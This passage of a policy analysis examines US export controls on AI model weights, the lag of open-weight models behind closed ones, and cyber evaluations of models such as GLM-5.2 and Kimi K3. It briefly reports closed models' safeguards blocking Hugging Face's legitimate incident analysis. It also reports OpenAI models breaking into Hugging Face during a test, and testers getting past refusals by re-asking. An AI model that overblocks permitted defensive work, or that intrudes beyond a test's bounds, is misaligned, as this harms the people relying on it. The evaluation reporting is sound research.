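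Supporters answer that developers do send weights abroad, to their own and their partners' data centers, where a rival could steal them. Biden's White House intended the control to restrict transfers to "non-trusted actors" and to set security standards so that developers could store weights safely around the world.

Heim's example was Microsoft's deal to build data centers with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Exporters had needed a license to ship advanced chips there since October 2023, and the US government could attach privately negotiated conditions to the license. Heim and Egan both thought publishing the terms for everyone was an improvement. Heim also said he would trust a Microsoft data center in the Emirates more than one run by a local company, and the rule's treatment of weights followed the same preference.

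The rule might also have helped developers turn down governments that asked for their own copy of a model. Egan noted that many governments wanted "sovereign AI", meaning more control over their own AI supply. A developer might have found it hard to refuse them while competitors were bidding for the same contract, but under the rule it could have cited the law as its reason. The rule would also have given the US government leverage in deals with other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists such leverage among the rule's three priorities, along with controlling technology and promoting American products.

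BIS was trying to set these terms early. Heim said that no public model had reached the threshold as of January 2025, so developers could not yet have placed covered copies of public models abroad. If BIS had waited until they had done so, it could not have been sure of recovering every copy. But according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the threshold, so acting early might have made little difference.

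#### Security abroad and at home

Egan did not expect the rule to make much difference to China's efforts to catch up, because the Chinese government was already investing heavily and much covert activity was under way. This was one reason she called the security rules "a really big part" of the controls.

Others wanted to keep this part even if the rest of the rule was dropped. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the security of important models stored abroad one of its three objectives for a successor rule. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked for "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers" in a letter about the replacement.

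Security conditions may matter more than the single date for theft in the table suggests, because every copy is another target. As a second illustration, take a developer with one copy of a model at home and ten abroad, and give each copy a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy that year is

1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43 percent.

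If better security cuts the chance at each foreign site to 1 percent, the total falls to

1 − 0.95 × 0.99^10 ≈ 14 percent.

The improvement would be smaller if a hacker could reach all the copies through the developer's network. Even if the foreign sites were perfectly secure, the total risk could not fall below the 5 percent risk at home.

Heim saw that as a serious gap. Developers train and run most of these models in the United States, and to his knowledge no American rule set security standards for the weights there. Export law cannot easily fill the gap, since moving weights within the country is not an export. Heim also thought that a thief was much more likely to hack into a system than to walk out of a data center with a hard drive, and that American providers were still vulnerable to hacking. He wanted domestic security standards at least as high as those for foreign sites.

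#### Training on rented computers

The control might have mattered most for foreign companies that wanted to train their own models on rented American chips, because they would expect to take the weights home. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) argues that keeping chips in American or allied data centers is not enough if adversaries can train advanced models there over the internet. CNAS therefore wanted to keep the protections for weights, which in its view "effectively control remote access risks". If the government dropped them, CNAS wanted cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train advanced models.

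The definition of controlled weights also mattered for chip sales. BIS required chip buyers under the license exception to sign a certification that they would not, without permission, rent out the chips to train controlled models for companies from outside the United States and the 18 listed places.

These measures would have slowed independent development, one of the five routes. A foreign company that could not rent enough American computing power, or could not take the finished weights home, would have had to find chips elsewhere. But it could have avoided the control on weights by training a model just below the threshold, by leaving a larger one on the rented machines and using it from abroad, or by publishing the weights, which did not require a license. CNAS's claim that the protections were effective therefore looks too strong.

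BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which limits Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad without controlling model weights. Rented computing power is therefore a weaker reason to bring back weight controls than it was to keep them in 2025.

#### How much supporters relied on the weights control

Many supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule cared mainly about chips, so they did not necessarily feel strongly about its control on weights. Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains the rule as a way to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. Anthropic's comment to BIS is almost entirely about chips, smuggling and the location of data centers. Its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), recommends three ways to strengthen the rule, none of which concerns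 weights. The full comment asks in a single clause for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without specifying which weights or what restrictions.

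## The case that the control leaks and does harm

Many critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, like many of its supporters, cared more about chips than weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and the European Commission criticized the rule in early 2025 without mentioning model weights. Writers who discussed weights tended to argue that the control would leak, or that governments should control something else.

These arguments do not depend on each other. Someone who thinks weight controls leak may still want strict limits on chips. Microsoft thought the rule would drive customers away but wanted to keep the security standards.

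### Open models and imitation

Under the rule, outsiders could still get something close to a controlled model without its weights, most obviously by using an open-weight model or by distilling the controlled one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only "at the right chokepoints".

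How much the leaks matter depends on who wants the model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones. Denying closed weights to a capable state gains little time, and the rule did not cover the open models that a small group is likely to use. The control would have mattered most for a group that had some chance of obtaining closed weights, could not build an equivalent, and needed more than the best open model could offer.

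The control also leaks through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected from an American one. Just Security notes that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's o1 model in this way. Distillation relies on the same internet access to American models that supporters said would limit the control's effect on foreign customers. The government could reduce the leak by restricting who gets an account, but this would shut out some of the customers the rule was supposed to spare.

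The rule could have encouraged developers to publish their weights. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) calls open release an "escape hatch". The company in Abu Dhabi that needed a license to send its weights to a partner in Egypt could have put them on a public website without one, and the partner could have downloaded them there like anyone else. Harithas expected this to push countries outside the favored group toward open models, and China, the biggest contributor of such models, to emerge as the leader.

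A company that wanted to sell its model would have had only a weak incentive to publish the weights, because publishing them gives the product away. The incentive would have been stronger for a government-funded laboratory that mainly wanted its country's businesses to use the model.

BIS responded to the complaint about open models by exempting closed models that are less capable than the best open one. Suppose a leading developer finishes a stronger model every three months, and open developers match each one after nine months. At any time, the control protects the three newest models. If the lag shrinks to three months, it protects only the newest, which is also the most likely to have abilities that nobody has prepared for. So open models shorten the time that each closed model is protected, but they do not make the control useless at the frontier.

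The government could try to close the gap by controlling open weights as well. Just Security expects such controls to be "porous and ineffective", because people could get around them through theft or intermediaries, as they already do with chips. Developers would also have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open release as it now exists. The controls might also restrict constitutionally protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

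### Customers and allies

The government's stated reasons for dropping the rule were mostly about the harm it would do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation. It adds that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS had described the rule shortly before as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

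None of these reasons is specifically about weights. The guidance BIS issued the same day was about chips. It warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, about letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and about schemes to divert chips.

Industry had been making similar complaints for months. On the day BIS issued the rule, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle said in a company statement that it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Nvidia had an interest in the outcome. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more from chip sales abroad than at home and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle.

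Oracle, which sells cloud computing, attacked the rule before BIS published it. In December, Oracle executive Glueck (2024) predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the plan would hand most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. A few weeks later, Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. The post does not show how Glueck arrived at this figure, which looks high for a rule that capped sales to most countries without ending them.

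Glueck's complaint about ordinary cloud services is more convincing. Banks, hospitals and retailers use AI for routine work such as detecting fraud. Hundreds of data centers around the world hold AI chips for such work, each with far too few to train a leading model. Glueck thought the rule would regulate nearly all of them to reach a few dangerous projects. But Glueck agreed that the United States must control foreign access to chips for designing weapons of mass destruction and for developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence.

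Microsoft took a milder position in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025). It objected to the limits on data centers in partner countries such as Poland, India, Israel and Singapore, where customers were already worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power later. Microsoft expected them to turn to Chinese suppliers, which would make the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". It compared the danger to China's rise in 5G telecommunications a decade earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) mentions another precedent, the spread of Chinese drones after the United States limited exports of its own.

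If these predictions were right, the control would weaken American oversight as well as reduce sales. The United States can attach conditions to the use of American technology, and an American developer can watch for misuse of a model it hosts, but neither can do much about a customer who has moved to a Chinese supplier.

Allied governments objected to being ranked. BIS's list of favored places included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members saw this as a challenge to the EU's single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which was about chips, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish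 research institute PISM, also discussed models, warning that countries in the second tier might have to import the most advanced ones.

#### Which costs apply to weights

The caps that angered Microsoft and Oracle did not apply to weights, and a government could control weights without them. Some of the other objections do apply to weight controls. BIS used the same list of places for weights as for chips, so a Polish company could not have used the license exception to receive a covered model, even at a data center in Germany.

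The security standards would also have been a burden. Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet the FedRAMP High standard and had no reason to. Heim thought the big cloud providers were already close to complying. Both can be true, because only facilities that held a covered model would have had to meet the standard. A developer could have served the world from a fairly small number of these facilities, though distant users might have waited longer for answers.

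Hosted access would have suited most customers, but not those who wanted their own copy of a model. Glueck asked how the rule would treat "sovereign" clouds and banks that run cloud systems in their own data centers. A bank in an unlisted country that had to keep its data on site probably could not have gotten a covered American model. It could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, possibly from China, in which case the American developer would have lost the sale and the bank would still have had a model.

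The United States would probably have lost little talent under the rule, because BIS exempted foreigners who were permanent employees of companies from the listed places. Visiting researchers and short-term contractors might have had more trouble. A control without such an exemption could be much more disruptive. Khawam reports that the June 2026 order against Anthropic required a license for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

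#### How supporters answer

Anthropic thought the framework would "solidify and grow" the American lead by keeping powerful computing infrastructure from China and letting the United States set standards for everyone else. The law firm Steptoe notes that other AI companies also supported it, while several prominent technology companies publicly criticized it.

Harithas worried about open models but also took the danger of having no rule seriously. Companies build data centers where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and some of those places may be unreliable partners and poorly protected against Chinese influence. Steptoe warned in May 2025 that replacing the rule with separate deals between governments could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

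Nobody can check the predictions of lost business or of time gained. Microsoft's account of its customers' anxiety is evidence that the announcement did some harm, but it does not show how many customers would have switched suppliers.

The Trump administration has since accepted a version of what it criticized. The November 2026 rule from BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore and Indonesia, which Microsoft had listed among the friends that Biden put in the second tier. BIS also threatens to downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion. The rule exempts American companies, so the burden falls mainly on others. Oracle still argues that export controls hurt the United States. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) wrote in June that passing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, would be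 a good way to put the United States in second place.

### Aiming at the wrong thing

Other critics accept that AI could be dangerous and that governments should act, but they think governments should start with something other than the weights, and they disagree about what.

One option is to concentrate on chips. Glueck wanted the government to find out who controls the very large data centers and who their customers are. Glueck wrote that data centers capable of training frontier models use so much power that "you can see them from Mars". A copy of a model, by contrast, fits on a portable drive. BIS moved toward this approach with its November 2026 rule.

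Chip controls can delay a rival that wants to train a frontier model or run one for millions of users. But they cannot fully replace protection for the weights, because a small group that has obtained a finished model may need only a few machines to run it.

Just Security proposes instead that developers assess the risks of each model before release, with independent oversight. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while less dangerous ones would stay open to all. Restrictions based on a model's abilities would apply to Americans and foreigners alike, whereas an export control depends on who the recipient is and does little about an American who misuses a model at home.

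This proposal needs tests that reliably find dangerous abilities, and it would not bind a foreign developer that decided to publish a similar model. If an assessment finds that a model is too dangerous to publish, somebody still has to stop its weights from being stolen or passed on. Risk assessments could, however, help a government decide which weights to control.

In *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics favors stronger defenses over export controls. It argues that AI is starting to look "less like uranium and more like malware", meaning that it is hard to contain, easy to adapt and most dangerous where people use it. The organization recommends encouraging open-source tools for defenders and improving monitoring, identity checks and security in the services people use to access models. It is skeptical of controls on chips as well as models,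 and suspects that some AI policy protects established companies more than national security.

The comparison with malware fits cyberattacks better than biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Identity checks and monitoring don't stop someone who runs a copy of the weights privately, and defenders need time to prepare. Defense and weight controls therefore partly complement each other, although a government with a limited budget and few experts may still have to choose which to do first.

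### Where the two sides part

Glueck and Microsoft, like the rule's supporters, wanted to keep the most dangerous uses of AI away from adversaries. Whether controlling weights is a good way to do this depends largely on the answers to five questions.

1. How soon do open models catch up? If they match the best closed models within weeks, the control protects almost nothing. If they take a year, it could give defenders useful time, at least against people who have no other way to get the capability.

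2. What does distillation carry over? A rival that can copy a model's dangerous abilities from its answers does not need the weights. If distillation mostly transfers style and routine skills, the weights remain worth guarding.

3. Can the law reach hosted models? A control on weights cannot stop distillation if foreigners can freely use the model. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has historically not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, provided that the user cannot download it or receive any code or controlled technology. The June 2026 order against Anthropic tested how far the government could depart from this.

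4. Are chips easier to control? Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Critics who favor chip controls think this makes weights a poor second choice. But companies can smuggle chips or rent them remotely, and more efficient training methods reduce the number a rival needs.

5. Does denial slow rivals or spur them? Anthropic expected restrictions to preserve the American lead. Microsoft and Harithas feared that they would create customers for Chinese technology and so strengthen the industry that the United States wanted to hold back. Both effects could occur, with a rival losing ground for a year or two while it builds suppliers of its own.

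## How soon open-weight models match closed ones, and whether they can be controlled too

In 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about two to ten months, depending on who measured and which abilities they tested. NTIA had asked the government in 2024 to track this lag. The lag matters for export controls because guarding a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equally good open one.

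Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model available now and finding out when a closed model first performed as well. A government that wants to guard a new closed model needs to know how long open developers will take to match it, which nobody can observe in advance. If the new model is an unusually big advance, matching it could take longer than the past lag suggests.

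### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than the best open model released by that day, and counted the time between the two dates as the lag.

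This test favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculate them many times from random samples of the results. They count an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the recalculations. If they required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an earlier average, from October 2025, of around three months.

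The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. The center estimates abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then compares the open model with the trend among leading American models.

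In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. It put the model about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, was 460 points ahead on the center's scale. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, that lead means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public.

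*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks by Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues, also found that open models lagged closed ones by more on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months). They counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score, usually in steps of five percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that open developers train harder for tests they can see. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and faults at those companies can lower the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

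The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that gives considerable weight to coding and office work done by AI agents. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed the best open models three to six points behind the leading closed ones in April. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts the index scores into a lag in months by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as each open model.

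The company sometimes revises its index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April and 44 in July, although the model had not changed.

### Cyber and biological abilities

General benchmark scores are a weak guide to misuse risk, since a model can be good at building web pages and bad at hacking. For export controls, the lag between open-weight and closed models matters most on dangerous tasks.

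In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports hacking tests of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

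The institute also ran GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The gap on the institute's tests has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

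CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the model's general and cyber abilities. Barry's short study *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) examined a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, using a cyber version of Epoch's index.

| Measured by | Abilities | Open model | Matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available each day | Varied | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
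| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

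Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is not consistently longer or shorter on cyber tasks than overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Epoch's estimate of the cyber lag is longer than its main estimate of the general lag, but the two come from different models and months. The size of the cyber lag probably depends largely on what each developer trains for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have been fine-tuning their open models to do better on cyber tasks.

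There is much less evidence about biology, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in that field. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open models. GPT-5.5 came first or close to it on tests of expert knowledge, but a ranking does not show how long open developers will take to catch up.

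When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards on sensitive biological questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. Supporters of the 2025 rule were especially worried about biological weapons, the area where they know least about how much delay a control could provide.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). American officials and executives had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

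Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57, comparable to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the launch, reports that Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3.

At first K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later released the weights. If it did so on the planned date, the weights came out 60 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which K3 roughly equals, and 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

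Broader measures put K3 further behind. scaling01 used the results then available to calculate a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch's index. The score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, implying a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four. Both suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and some of its ability may have come from distillation.

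K3 was also weaker at hacking than its general scores would lead one to expect. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

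K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In a separate run earlier in July, CAISI recorded 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. The runs are not strictly comparable, but K3 appears to have matched Opus 4.8 in general use while trailing it at writing attacks.

In the simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and deliberately included a path for the attacker, so this result applies at most to small, poorly protected systems.

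Closed developers soon moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* scores Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 51 and K3 at 44 on a later version of the same general index.

### What the lag leaves for a control to gain

Guarding a closed model's weights can keep its abilities from outsiders at most until an open model matches it, and for less time if distillation or independent training is quicker. In measurements from 2026, open models caught up about two months after the closed model's release for everyday coding and office work, if K3 is typical, and four to seven months after release for hacking.

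The weights may need protection for longer than that, because developers have them before the public release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that its employees had been able to use a version of the model since 24 February. If a thief could have copied the weights that day, counting from the announcement would understate the delay from good security by six weeks.

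scaling01 extended the trend among Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's general level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Following the fastest-improving Chinese companies instead gave a date in late December 2026. Both projections imply a much longer lag than the one of around five months found by looking backward from K3.

Open-weight models may have caught up sooner on hacking alone. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold by the time Z.ai published its weights, no more than about five months after Anthropic's announcement. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 further behind. If he counted from the model's debut in August, six to seven months earlier would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

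Some outsiders would wait longer than L because they cannot run the newest open model themselves. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Someone who wants to avoid cloud companies needs a model that fits on an ordinary gaming computer, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models match the frontier within a year.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for anyone willing to rent chips. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

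#### Whether a few months help

A delay of a few months before open-weight models catch up can help defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving leading security firms and researchers early access to their best hacking models so that they can find flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers do. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions these programs in connection with 442 flaws that Linux kernel developers disclosed over three days in July.

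A head start in finding flaws helps users only once they install the fixes, so software companies also have to deliver fixes quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Firefox had not yet sent them to users.

Lambert doubts that the delay prevents much harm. In early October 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

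After a wave of serious software flaws came to light later that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. A month or two without a visible disaster is weak evidence, because attackers may take longer than that to start using a new tool and victims often discover intrusions late.

#### The cap in the 2025 rule

The January 2025 rule wrote this limit into law by exempting closed models behind the best open one. But BIS compared models by the number of operations used to train them, and open developers now need so few operations to build competitive models that the exemption might rarely have applied.

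Grok 4, a closed model from the American company xAI, scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2. The difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

If published methods can match Kimi K2.5 with about as many operations as Moonshot used, Grok 4 would have been above both the 10^26 threshold and the exemption's cut-off, unless an earlier open model had set the cut-off much higher. xAI would still have needed a license to export weights that were no better than those anyone could download for free.

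BIS could have avoided this by comparing test scores directly, but the length of the control would then have depended on the choice of tests. Ihle and colleagues' figures imply that it would have lasted four to six months with public benchmarks and eight to ten with private ones, so exporters would have had a strong reason to argue for public benchmarks.

### Stopping a release at home

The obvious fix is to control open weights as well. A government can stop a developer on its own territory from publishing a model if it acts before the upload, but it cannot recall a model that a foreign developer has already published.

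To control American open-weight releases, BIS would have to narrow its exclusion for published material, as it has done for some encryption software and firearm files. Developers would then need a license before posting weights above some level of ability.

Such a rule would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they publish. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over rules that required an export license to post encryption source code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favor. The court later withdrew the opinion so more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened the rules before those judges decided it.

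Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers read code to learn how something works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers. However, researchers publish weights so others can study them.

The free-speech protections that Vagle wants in any licensing system would probably mean clear criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a court. A short deadline would make it difficult to assess dangerous abilities, because testing a model thoroughly takes time. The government could reduce this problem by testing models during training, but it would then have to know about them well before release.

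In August 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. It reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If a review finds a problem in a closed model, the developer can still fix or withdraw it after launch. A review of an open model is useful only before release, so leaving open models out is hard to justify on safety grounds.

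#### The industry's letter

Much of the technology industry opposes restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter dated 24 July, three days before K3's weights were due. Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. It warns that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips for open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on.

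The letter's signatories concede the main risk, which is that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

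An incident that month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that went wrong. Uren says Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

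Closed developers could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions. That would not help a company that refuses to send sensitive evidence to an outside service during an attack.

Open weights help attackers as well, and attackers may be quicker to use them. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. The safeguards built into open models do little to stop attackers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits.

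The letter's proposal to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" is the weakest part of its case. That standard works for products that a company can recall, but with open weights, the first demonstrated harm would come after everyone already had the model.

#### How much delay a domestic rule would add

Controlling American open models would currently delay the spread of capabilities very little, because the best open models are Chinese. The three leading open models that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models, the lag behind closed models was almost unchanged for every period since July 2024. If American companies had published no weights since then, outsiders would have waited about as long for open models to match closed ones.

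A domestic rule would make a difference if an American developer planned to publish weights well ahead of the Chinese models. If a company wanted to release an open model as capable as the best closed one on the day the closed one came out, a license requirement could delay the spread of that capability until Chinese open models caught up. BIS could limit the rule to such cases by exempting weights no more dangerous than those already public. Most American open releases would then not need a license, and the constitutional dispute would concern only a few models.

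### After a foreign release

Foreign governments had 11 days between K3's announcement and the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the planned release. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped the release.

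Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that when Z.ai launched the model in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It published the weights later. Outsiders can ask a developer for such a delay but can't force one. The Chinese government could, and in July it was already considering its own export limits.

American officials were discussing punishment instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on X in late July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese AI companies, Uren reports. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods, software and technology. Uren thought it seemed certain that the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

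Listing Moonshot would restrict what others can sell to it but would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. It could slow Moonshot's next model by making chips harder to get, so it is in effect a form of chip control. It might also discourage other Chinese companies from publishing weights, though a company that has already lost access to American suppliers has less reason to please the US government.

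The United States could also ban Americans from using Chinese open models. Uren argues against this because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for security work, including at Hugging Face. Law-abiding American defenders would lose access to them, while foreign attackers could keep using them. A ban might protect American companies' revenue, but it would not slow proliferation.

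Khawam claims that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The computers that run a model could be one, though the published file cannot. K3 needs around 20 advanced chips just to hold its weights, so many users will rent them from a hosting company. Governments could require hosts to watch for attacks and cut off customers who carry them out, which would restore some of the oversight that a closed developer has.

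Moonshot's license already requires some hosting companies to deal with it directly. According to TechInformed, qualifying businesses that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement, while companies that use it only internally do not. Moonshot probably wants the revenue, and the terms would not deter a criminal, but they show that there are few enough large hosts for someone to find them and negotiate with them.

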